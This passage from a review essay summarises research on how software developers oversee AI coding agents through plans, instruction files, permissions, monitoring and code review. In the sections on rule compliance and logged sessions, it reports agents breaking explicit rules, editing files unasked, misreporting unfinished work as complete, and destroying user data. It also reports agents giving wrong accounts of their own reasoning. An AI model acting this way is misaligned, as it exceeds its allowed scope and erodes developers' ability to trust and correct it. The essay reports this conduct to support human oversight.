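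Participants who worked incrementally succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who used the one-shot approach. An issue counted as a success if the participant was satisfied enough to submit the change, or would have been after some final configuration or testing. Incremental work took more prompts, 11.0 per issue compared with 7.0.

The likely explanation is that mistakes are harder to repair after a one-shot attempt. An attempt that works leaves the developer little to do, but if it fails, she has to understand a large change she didn't write, and the agent's reasons for it, before she can repair it. A developer who works in steps finds the mistake while the change is still small.

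However, the size of the difference is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many issues each percentage is based on, and their other figures don't make this clear. At one point they count 18 issues for the incremental group, but 83% of 18 is about 15, which would leave the one-shot group with only one of the study's 16 successes. Whatever the correct split, both groups were so small that one or two issues could change the percentages noticeably.

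Even exact counts wouldn't show that working in steps caused the better results, because participants chose their own approach. A developer must already understand an issue fairly well to divide it sensibly. The incremental group read existing code in 15 of their 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 in the one-shot group. They also gave the agent expert knowledge, such as how the project usually handles something, in 64% of their prompts for code changes, compared with 47% in the one-shot group. Participants solved 14 of the 22 issues in which they supplied such knowledge and 2 of the 7 in which they didn't. So the steps may have helped, or developers who already knew what to do may have been more likely to work in steps.

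The issues may also have differed between the groups. One participant trusted the agent with self-contained issues but guided it through those that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the incremental group had harder issues, and the figures understate the benefit of working in steps. But some participants may have prompted for everything at once because they couldn't see how to divide a difficult issue, which would bias the comparison the other way. The groups also weren't cleanly separate, since a developer could start with one prompt for everything and switch to steps when the result wasn't good enough. A fair test would assign the approach at random. Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from so few cases.

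Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did vary the plan deliberately, across 21,120 runs in which an agent worked on benchmark problems with one of four models and one of eight variations of a plan. The agent solved more problems with a standard plan than with no plan, but a poor plan was worse than none. This is better evidence that the content of a plan affects results. Because the agent worked alone, though, the experiment doesn't show whether developers should stop to check after each step.

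### How plans fail

A plan can be too vague. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. If an agent takes this literally, it writes code for a trip with a stop at T, when the developer wanted a setting for how long the stop should last. Developers often can't tell in advance how much detail an agent needs. One found it necessary to specify Python even when that seemed obvious. Another compared writing a coherent prompt to writing a story, but he gave himself about 15 seconds to do it. Some developers therefore have the agent ask the questions. One of the Reddit users describes a feature, tells the agent to "grill" him about it, and answers its questions until it has no more.

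Long sessions also fill the context, the text that the model works from, with old attempts and abandoned decisions. One interviewee noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began to do things he hadn't asked for. Developers disagree about how long chats should be. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 29 respondents kept long chats so that the agent would retain the context, and only three kept them short. But among the observed developers, five preferred short chats and two preferred long ones.

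Saving the plan in a file, as three of the 13 did, lets a developer start a fresh conversation without losing the decisions. But the file can become outdated. Of the 85 plans that Abubakar and colleagues found, 78 were committed once and never revised. If the work departed from the plan, an agent that reads the file months later will get a wrong description of the code.

A plan can also be too long to check. The files averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. At 250 words a minute, that one would take about 20 minutes to read and much longer to compare with the code. The developers with 70-step plans partly avoided this problem because they could examine each piece when they came to it, whereas someone who approves an entire plan at once has to find its mistakes before seeing any results.

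Approving a plan also doesn't replace checking the work. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and one said he looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that agents do depart from their plans, and that reminding them of the plan during a run reduced this. Even an agent that follows every step has to guess at whatever the plan leaves out. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said he could see those guesses only when he reviewed the result.

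## Standing instructions, permissions and approval of actions

A plan covers one task, but many of a developer's instructions apply to every task, such as running the tests with a particular command, not installing new packages, and staying away from the live database. Developers can give these instructions in advance in an instruction file or set limits in the agent's permission settings. Dhanorkar and colleagues count both as a priori control. All 17 of their interviewees agreed that agents need limits, but they differed in how much they did to set them. One spent a lot of time on configuration, and another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A third used the default mode and had not "messed around with the configurations too much". A fourth had little say because another team had set up the agent.

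Several interviewees felt they had little control over how the agent worked. The researchers think this is partly because most of them steered it with prompts rather than standing instructions. One interviewee who maintained an instruction file called it "the most important asset".

### What developers put in instruction files

Each tool looks for the instruction file under a fixed name, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex and several others. Huang and colleagues found that 3 of the 13 developers they observed used standing rules, as did 18 of the 99 they surveyed. Two of the observed developers had written down their preferences for readable code and for writing tests before the code. Others used rules to describe the project's requirements or to correct something the agent kept doing. These numbers are low for people who otherwise planned so carefully, but the survey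 may have missed some users of instruction files because it asked an open question about prompting and respondents may not have thought to mention them.

The files themselves are easier to study, because open-source projects publish them. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 files from 1,925 GitHub projects. The median length was between 336 and 535 words, depending on the tool. The researchers read a sample of 332 and sorted their contents into 16 topics. The table shows the five most common topics and two rare ones, with invented examples for the shop's website.

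| Topic | Share of files | What the shop's file might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | The command that runs the tests |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | How to name functions, and which library to use for forms |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Where the code for sign-up, orders and payments is |
| Development process | 65.1% | How to write the message that goes with a commit |
| Building and running | 63.0% | How to start the site on the developer's own computer |
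| Security | 14.8% | Never put a password in the code |
| Performance | 14.5% | How fast a page has to load |

Most of this helps the agent navigate the project. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers provide few safeguards against insecure code. That may be right, but the counts would look the same if developers handled security through permissions or in review and so had no need to mention it in the file.

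Developers keep revising their instruction files. Depending on the tool, they had changed 59% to 67% of the files more than once, usually one to three days apart. One developer added a rule to write tests for every change, and another corrected a single word in a setup command. Developers add far more than they delete. The median edit to Claude Code files added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. Developers have a reason to add a rule when the agent makes a mistake, but they rarely have a reason to remove one.

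Old rules can therefore pile up, and agents may follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether instruction files improve results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python projects, though the experiment could have missed a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the file reduced needless runs of the full test suite.

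### Why a written rule can fail

A rule in an instruction file becomes part of the model's context, along with the developer's prompt, the code and the results of earlier commands. This makes the model's next request more likely to follow the rule. But the surrounding program doesn't check requests against the file, so it carries out those that break a rule just as it does any others. Suppose the shop's file bars new packages, and the agent, asked for a working phone number check, finds a popular package that provides one. The agent will probably not use the package, but the developer can't rely on that, because the rule is only one line among many in the context.

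Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow such rules in real projects. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits by agents, turned the rules into small test scripts, and ran them on the commits. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never, so the overall rate is a poor predictor for any particular rule. Compliance varied with both the kind of rule and the tool. The method only works for rules whose effects show up in a commit, so it couldn't test "never open the password file", for instance.

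In the *Harness-IF* (2026) tests, agents broke rules that required something 23.8% of the time and rules that forbade something 20.8% of the time. They do much worse when a rule conflicts with the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. Some of these rules required the agent to refuse the work or hand it over to a person, and without a reminder none of the four ever did. This was partly because they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when the researchers quoted the prohibition to them, three of the four never refused, and the fourth refused in at most 10% of cases. Presumably the agents had been given a task that the rule prohibited, and they usually put the task ahead of the rule.

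Reorganizing the file is unlikely to solve this. McMillan, cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and detected no effect of the file's structure on whether the agent complied.

### Limits that the program enforces

Permission settings work differently, because the surrounding program applies them before it carries out a request. If the shop's developer blocks a command that alters the live database, the model can still issue it, but the program won't run it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between configuration files, which can record which actions an agent may take on its own, and rules and guidance files, which influence how it behaves.

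Developers can list actions that the agent may always or never take, and have the program prompt them about everything else. Some tools also support hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work, such as after every edit. Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of their files and systems. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees used a sandbox because he could never be certain what an agent would do.

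Some evidence suggests that enforcement helps. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

But a program can only enforce what someone has spelled out. It can block a command, but "don't make this more complicated than it needs to be" would be hard to enforce this way. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits based on failures they had met or could imagine, so there may be no limit to stop a failure that nobody expected. Permissions also don't specify what the developer wants done. An agent allowed to edit any file in the shop's project could rewrite the payment page while adding a phone-number field, all without exceeding its permissions.

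Open-source projects contain written instructions for coding agents far more often than settings or hooks. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) found instruction files in 90.6% of 2,853 projects that had files for coding agents. Settings files were common only in projects set up for Gemini (62.3%). For Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, neither settings nor hooks appeared in more than 20% of projects. These counts probably understate how many developers set limits, because the researchers looked only at files stored with the project, and many people keep their permissions on their own computers. Of the 203 users Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% said they restricted what the agent could access, and only 20% said they logged or audited its actions.

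### How an action can do harm that no diff shows

A diff shows only changes to the project's files. While adding the phone-number field, the agent might run a test that empties the customer table. The rows are in the database, so the diff would show only the new form field. A diff also doesn't show what the agent has read. If the agent opens a file of passwords to find out why a connection fails, the passwords become part of the text sent to the model, often on another company's servers. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said they didn't know what happened to data once it had gone to the model, and one worried about customer data in particular.

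The developer also reads the diff only after the run, and rejecting the change then won't restore the deleted rows or take back the passwords. Approval comes before the action, so it can prevent this kind of harm, but the developer has to predict what a command will do.

Approval requests often give the developer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to a failure of human review. In 80 reports the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Requests usually show the command but not its effect on the files, so a request to run a script may show only the script's name. The reports don't measure how risky auto-approval is, because people who use it without trouble have nothing to report.

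Some developers monitor an agent's actions without reading the code it writes. Huang and colleagues observed two developers who rejected packages that their agents tried to install, although neither was reading the code diffs. Both were working outside their usual field, where they could judge whether the program needed another package more easily than whether the code was good.

### How closely developers look before approving

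Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. These included reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production settings, and 64% of people said they often approved at least one type this way. The researchers found no clear link between how carefully people reviewed code and how closely they looked at actions.

| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
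|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Reported no such incident or practice | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between 61% and 67% is not statistically significant, but the groups are too small to rule out a fairly large difference, so the two habits may still be related. If the true figure for the less careful reviewers is 67%, the confidence interval that Wu and colleagues report is compatible with anything from about 45% to 74% for the careful ones. Still, 64 people who said they read the code carefully also said they often let actions through without a close look.

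The 64% figure also makes the habit look more common than it is for any one type of action, because it includes everyone who has it for at least one of the seven. The share was highest, at 36%, for using the internet or outside services, and was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Someone who allows web searches without checking them but checks everything else counts towards the 64%, and may be behaving sensibly.

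Developers who inspected diffs also tended to be more careful about approving four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a diff gives developers something concrete to check. That makes sense for a change to production settings, which can appear as a diff, but reading a secret doesn't produce one. It seems at least as likely that people who inspect diffs are more inclined to check things for themselves.

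Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with other protections. They compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval of the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review, though the correlations were weak to moderate. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of a safeguard. The link between autonomy and approval may be partly a matter of definition, since letting an agent work independently more or less means checking it less. But autonomy in documentation and research wasn't linked to approval at all, so the two questions can't have measured quite the same thing.

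The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did.

### Why developers might approve without a close look

Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. To test this, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The odds of often approving without close review were 3.02 times as high for people who knew of an incident as for people who didn't before the adjustment, and 2.76 times as high after it, so heavier use, measured in this way, explains little of the difference. But the survey didn't count approval requests, and two people who use an agent every day may see very different numbers of them.

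That number matters if the cause is fatigue. Of the 16 agent users studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned on auto-approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Fatigue plausibly explains much of the careless approval, but it would explain the gap between 70% and 43% only if people who know of incidents also get more requests, which is possible but untested.

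Approving quickly can also be sound judgment. In a well-isolated environment with no real customer data, a bad command does little harm, and a developer could reasonably save her attention for the code. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. The environment affected participants' decisions, as did the risk and scope of the action, whether it fit the task, and how well the person knew the agent. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or access to sensitive data. Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey answered similarly and gave secrets the most scrutiny.

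However, developers who gave agents more freedom didn't use more safeguards, which suggests that isolation isn't the main explanation. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the people who approved freely also restricted the agent's access, which would be a more direct test. They also didn't ask about lists of pre-approved actions. Isolation probably justifies approving freely for some respondents without explaining the overall pattern. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that isolation also has to be set up correctly. It offers little protection for a password inside the sandbox with the agent.

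Letting agents do more could even be why some developers are aware of incidents. The survey's question covered both incidents and worrying practices, such as an agent writing passwords into code, and a developer who lets an agent do more has more chances to see these. Wu and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the awareness or the habit came first. Some developers may also rely on stopping the agent when something looks wrong, which would fit Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve and interrupt more often.

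Deciding in advance doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer of these actions than asking them to approve each action or leaving the review to a model. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

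One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* partly allows this by limiting what "Always Allow" permits. One click in the ordinary version gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool, whereas each click in the new version applied only within a stated boundary, so a user who clicked just to dismiss the request gave the agent less access.

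## Watching a run and correcting it

An agent can stay within its permissions and still build the wrong thing. The developer may notice this while the agent is working or only after it finishes, and can then tell the agent what to change or make the change by hand. Park and colleagues describe how these choices connect in a model with seven stages.

### From Sheridan's five stages to seven

Sheridan's scheme for overseeing machines such as autopilots, known as human supervisory control, has five stages, which Park and colleagues reorganised for coding agents.

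| Sheridan's stage | What the supervisor does | Counterpart for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Learns what the system can do, then sets the goal, limits and approach | Plan, which now includes the first instructions |
| Teach | Turns the plan into commands the system can carry out | Teach, which now means only correcting the agent |
| Monitor | Observes the system and judges whether it is on course | Monitor during the run and Review after it, with Wait for the times when the developer isn't watching |
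| Intervene | Revises the instructions or takes more direct control | Teach or Manual Fix |
| Learn | Reflects on what happened, to plan better next time | Update Assets |

In Sheridan's scheme, a supervisor who intervenes can go back to the Teach step and give new instructions. If the work has gone well, the supervisor moves on to Learn and uses the lessons in the next Plan.

The scheme needed changing because coding agents choose their own steps. Someone has to translate a plan into commands for a robot, but an agent can work from a plan in ordinary language. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching". Agents can also run for a long time without input, so the developer can do something else. Review probably became a stage of its own because code is hard to judge while it is changing. Watching an autopilot hold its course is much the same as checking the result, but an agent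 can take a series of sensible-looking steps and still produce a feature that doesn't work.

Park and colleagues drafted their framework after eight sessions and checked it against the other 11, removing one stage and adding one loop. Participants had seen Sheridan's scheme before they drew their own diagrams, so the parts of the framework that differ from it, such as Wait and the separate Review, are more convincing than the parts that match it.

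### One task through the loops

One developer's remarks cover much of the cycle, though Park and colleagues don't narrate any session from start to finish. The developer was adding diagram support to a maths generator. The plan included conditions the result had to meet and matching tests. While an agent ran, the developer would do other work or watch YouTube. In Review, the developer first counted how many tests passed and then tried the feature by hand. Park and colleagues draw this repeated checking as a loop within Review, and repeated revision of a plan as a loop within Plan.

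Suppose the tests passed but the labels appeared outside the diagrams. The developer could describe the fault to the agent (Teach). The agent would then start work again, and the developer would return to Monitor or Wait, then to Review. If the developer instead moved the labels by hand (Manual Fix), they would go straight back to Review because there would be no new run to watch. Once the diagrams looked right, the developer could record in the instruction file where labels belong, for the next plan.

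A developer who watches can leave this cycle earlier. Another participant, who was building a web game prototype, alternated between reading the agent's output and doing something else, and would stop the agent if something seemed "really off". In the framework, the developer goes back to Plan when a problem is fundamental. For smaller problems, some participants sent the agent another message without stopping it.

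### How closely developers watch

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did look at it or at its action log usually skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small. If a run takes under a minute, the developer loses little by waiting for the result.

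A year later, 57% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Longer runs may have given developers more reason to watch. But the two groups were also quite different, and a developer who glances at the screen every few minutes could give the same answer as one who follows every step.

Developers seem to watch an agent closely less often than they check its work afterwards. In the first 30 Reddit threads that Park and colleagues coded, they marked 366 excerpts about Review and only 73 about Monitor. These counts measure what people write about, not how they spend their time. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from *SWE-chat*, a study of about 6,000 logged sessions. Users interrupted the agent partway in 5% of interactions but objected to its output in 41% of turns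 (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages).

Much of what a developer can read during a run is the agent's own description of its reasoning, which can be wrong. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and it sounded just as confident then as when it was right. Some interviewees relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long or a conversation with too many turns. These signs are easy to notice, but they don't show what has gone wrong, and neither appears when an agent quickly builds the wrong thing.

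The agent's stated reasoning can still be useful. If the shop's developer reads that the agent is about to redesign the sign-up page, she can stop it, even if the reasons it gives are inaccurate. The commands and file changes are a better record of what it has done.

### Ways of stepping in

Developers who notice a problem can refuse an action, redirect the agent or take over, and Huang and colleagues observed all three. The two developers who rejected new packages are examples of the first. Four of the 13 followed the agent's stated reasoning to decide when to intervene. One of the four, who was doing unfamiliar work, used a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) to fix the agent's faulty code.

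Nine developers were working within their expertise and reviewed every change. When something needed revising, five prompted the agent and four edited the code themselves. One of the five wanted to "keep everything in the chat context" so that the agent would have a record of the correction. One of the four thought that editing by hand would save him from explaining everything again later. Both concerns are reasonable, because a manual edit is often quicker than writing a correction in the chat, but an agent that still has the old version in its context may not account for the edit.

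Another problem arises when a developer and the agent work on the same files at the same time. One developer was restructuring code himself and using the agent only to explain how the program fitted together, but the agent changed a file he was editing without being asked.

Redirecting an agent during a run doesn't always work, either. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave the agent the right information partway through, but it didn't get back on track, so the interviewee had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This may be partly because the wrong attempt stays in the conversation after a correction. A developer on Reddit described a similar problem in long sessions, where the agent built each fix on its own earlier assumptions. Restarting removes those assumptions, along with some good work.

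### What makes developers step in, and when they want the agent to ask

Wu and colleagues' respondents cited wrong or unwanted work more than dangerous actions as a reason for stepping in. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Many also stepped in because the agent's approach was wrong or overcomplicated (54%) or because it had changed more than they asked (51%). Fewer did so because it was about to change files it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%). These are shares of people who chose each reason, so they don't show how often each problem occurs.

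Some 65% of respondents wanted an agent to pause and check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Wu and colleagues then tested whether people wanted check-ins at the points where they had had to step in. Using the answers of 196 people, they compared every reason for intervening with every kind of check-in and found a significant positive link in 14 of the 70 pairs.

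| Reason for stepping in | Check-in wanted | Among people who gave this reason | Among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| It changed more than requested | When it departs from the original plan | 59% | 34% |
| It used too much time or budget | When time or model use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Some of these links between faults and check-ins may arise only because people who tick many boxes in one question also tick many in another. However, that habit alone should spread the links more evenly, and nine of the 14 pairs involved the agent exceeding its scope, while none involved risky commands. It also makes sense that risky commands showed no link, because a developer can want a warning before a deletion without ever having had to stop one.

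Check-ins like these could replace some of the watching. In the shop's case, the agent might ask whether the phone number should be optional instead of editing four files on the wrong assumption. But each question interrupts the developer, and an agent that has misunderstood a request may not recognise that it needs to ask.

### Corrections in 20,574 logged sessions

Tang and colleagues looked for such misunderstandings in records of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had either published their chat histories with their code or agreed to public logging, so the sample leans towards early adopters and leaves out private projects.

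The researchers counted an "episode" of misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work in the chat. A language model read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the model discarded those that the conversation didn't support, such as cases where the agent had done something questionable but the developer hadn't objected. This left 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

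In one episode, a developer asked whether a page could be paginated, meaning split into numbered pages. The agent instead made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In another, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format. The developer wanted an explanation, and also wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

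The paper's abstract puts the share of "visible resolutions" that required explicit user correction at 91.49%. That is a share of a small subset. The logs showed how the problem was settled in only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes, or 9.33%. This is probably because people complain when something fails but often say nothing when it works. In those 1,504 episodes:

- the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, or about 1,376 cases;
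- the developer took over in 5.52%;
- the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The result also depends on the counting method, which usually misses mistakes that the agent repairs before the developer comments or that the developer quietly fixes. The 91% therefore can't show what share of agents' mistakes a person needs to catch. It does suggest that when developers complain and the log shows a solution, the agent usually made the repair at their request. Even that may be overstated, since a developer who gives up on the agent and fixes the code by hand has little reason to say so in the chat.

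Other results don't depend on knowing how the episode ended. An episode could have more than one label. The most common was breaking an explicit instruction (38%), followed by misreading what the developer wanted (27%) and misreporting the work (23%), for instance by claiming an unfinished feature was complete. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents likewise said they often saw agents claim completion when parts were missing or broken. Misreporting is a particular problem for a developer who doesn't watch the run, because the agent's closing message may be the first thing she reads.

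In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. In one of those, the agent's configuration changes destroyed a website's user data. The severity labels are fairly rough, since the model's label matched the human experts' final label only 64% of the time. Tang and colleagues warn that the low rate of damage doesn't prove agents are safe, because the developers in these sessions were there to object.

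Episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or making false reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that passes its tests more than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly, but they did not test this explanation with their logs. The mix of tools and tasks also changed over this period, although the trends had the same direction when the researchers analyzed agents in editors and agents in terminals separately.

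### Demands and coping strategies on Reddit

Park and colleagues used their seven stages to analyse the Reddit threads, and found three demands that came up in several stages.

1. *Keeping the work in line with what the developer intended.* Developers looked for agents that changed their own success criteria or got stuck during a run, and for unrequested extras afterwards. One considered any work outside the plan a problem, even if it looked reasonable on its own.
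2. *Getting good code as well as working code.* Agents could follow the plan and still produce repetitive or overly defensive code, so developers asked for improvements or made them by hand.
3. *Continuing to understand the program.* Some developers talked with the model while it worked, and others read the code afterwards. One still wrote the difficult architectural parts personally.

These demands can conflict. An agent that finishes a feature without needing correction saves the developer effort but gives her fewer chances to learn how the feature works.

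The researchers also found three strategies for coping. One was to plan more carefully, in the hope of having less to watch and correct later. For example, a developer recommended writing a one-line definition of "done" before the run, such as a particular test passing with no changes outside a named file. This makes it easy to notice when the agent strays from the task.

Some developers also shared the supervision with other agents. They had one agent write code and another criticise it until the critic found nothing more to fix. This can remove routine faults before a person looks at the code, but the developer has to decide beforehand what the critic should check and when the exchange should end. Developers kept some supervision for themselves because delegating it would take longer or because they wanted to keep understanding the code.

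Developers also saved repeated corrections in forms they could reuse. One kept a file of the agent's mistakes, with a standing instruction for the agent to add to it. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check that looked for the problems they described before each commit.

Park and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these strategies reduced total effort. They propose testing, for example, whether more planning leads to less correction later. It may well do so for some tasks, but a developer could spend an hour planning a feature that the agent would have built correctly from a two-sentence prompt.

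### Several agents at once

While one agent runs, a developer can start another. One of Park and colleagues' participants planned the next task while waiting and handed that over too. Huang and colleagues found that four of their 13 observed developers and 31 of their 99 survey respondents used several agents. Seventeen of the respondents mentioned working on tasks in parallel, and ten mentioned combining agents with different abilities, so using several agents doesn't always mean supervising several runs at once.

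Running parallel sessions has also become common enough for researchers to recruit people with long experience of it. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 people at one research organisation about how they coordinate and monitor these sessions. Ten had worked this way more than 30 times. Half of the 14 were PhD research interns, so heavy users are not all senior engineers.

The developer's time limits how many agents she can watch. Suppose the shop's developer has agents that run for ten minutes per task, and she needs five minutes to check each result and give the next instructions. With one agent, she has ten minutes in every 15 to watch it or do something else. With three, she spends the full 15 minutes checking and instructing, and has no time to watch any of them. A fourth agent would sit idle until she got to it. In Park and colleagues' terms, she has no time left for Monitor, and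 she spends the Wait for one agent on Plan or Review for another.

None of these studies measured how attention changes as developers add agents. Wu and colleagues cite older research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. In their own survey, respondents who found it more mentally demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), and it doesn't show that one caused the other. Pressure to deliver might lead people both to take on too much at once and to approve code too quickly.

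Some of the Reddit users monitor their agents with software. One set up monitors to detect agents that were stuck, so that other agents could help them. Another built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, and freezes and alerts the developer if anything unusual happens. These tools save developers attention when a problem is easy to recognise, such as when an agent has stopped responding or keeps repeating a failed command. They are less likely to help when an agent has misunderstood its task, which was the most common reason Wu and colleagues' respondents gave for stepping in, because a person or program may not be able to detect the misunderstanding without information about what the developer meant.

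## Reading and revising the agent's code

A developer who has no time to watch an agent work can still read the code it produced. Nine of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed read every change their agents made. Seven of those nine also checked the result, five from the command line (for instance, by running tests) and two by trying out the program's interface.

Three others let the agent write the code and didn't necessarily read it. One was building a login system, another was improving a tutorial for a dashboard, and the third was debugging the display of an object-detection program. They followed the agent's decisions sceptically and checked what the program did on the screen. The last of the 13 had no agent-written code to review, because he made the changes himself and used the agent only for explanations.

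Huang and colleagues connect the difference to expertise, since the nine worked in their own fields and the three didn't. This is plausible because a diff is of little use to someone who can't judge the code in it. But all three were also working on things they could see on a screen, which is another reason to check there. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the nine, who was replacing a set of interface components. It describes this developer as working within their expertise in one passage and outside it in another.

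People probably also read more carefully when researchers are watching. In Wu and colleagues' survey, where nobody was watching and many respondents were less experienced, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

### Why agent-written code is hard to review

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reviews an agent's diff like a colleague's, looking over all the files first, then the main features or areas that changed, then the smaller things. For the phone-number field on the shop's sign-up form, the developer might first check that only the four expected files have changed, then read the code that saves the number, and check the field's label last.

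The same interviewee compared agent-written code to someone else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than one's own. Another spent quite a while understanding the code before making a very small change to something like a font size. Someone who writes a function knows what each line is for and which alternatives she rejected, but a reviewer has to work this out from the code. This also applies to a colleague's code, but the reviewer can usually ask the colleague, whereas an agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

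Only 2% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that reviewing agent-written code was generally not challenging. Large or multi-file changes were difficult for 55%, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. In the shop's case, such a problem might be a check that accepts every phone number the developer thinks to try but rejects numbers that start with a plus sign. The code would be tidy and the variable names sensible, so nothing would draw her attention to the missing case.

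When a pull request contains a lot of AI-generated code, 57% of respondents pay more attention to whether the change is unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% review it roughly as they would any other.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. At least 42 respondents must have both agreed with this and said that they carefully review most or all of the code, because the two groups add up to more than the whole sample. Some of them may be falling behind, and others may not mean line-by-line reading when they say "carefully". Half of the respondents admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

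Reading every line doesn't guarantee understanding, either. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit", but he said he was no judge of Go. He would presumably still count as a careful reviewer in a survey. Another interviewee said that when the agent used a library he had never worked with, he usually had to trust it.

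### Asking the agent to revise, or editing by hand

The nine developers who read every change were almost evenly split between asking the agent for revisions and editing by hand. The three who didn't necessarily read the code had the agent revise it, which is unsurprising because editing by hand requires finding the right lines first.

One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that after each fix by the agent, the developer has to review the code again, because the agent may have changed other things as well. For example, if the shop's developer asks it to accept numbers with a plus sign, it could also reorganise the function that checks e-mail addresses. She can be sure that nothing else has changed if she makes this change herself.

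Some faults are also hard to put into words. A developer whom Huang and colleagues observed had asked an agent for an animated web banner "I don't know, 30 times" without getting what they wanted. Developers disagreed about whether to let the agent analyse system-wide errors in its own code. Two did so, while another developer and a survey respondent refused to "waste time" on it.

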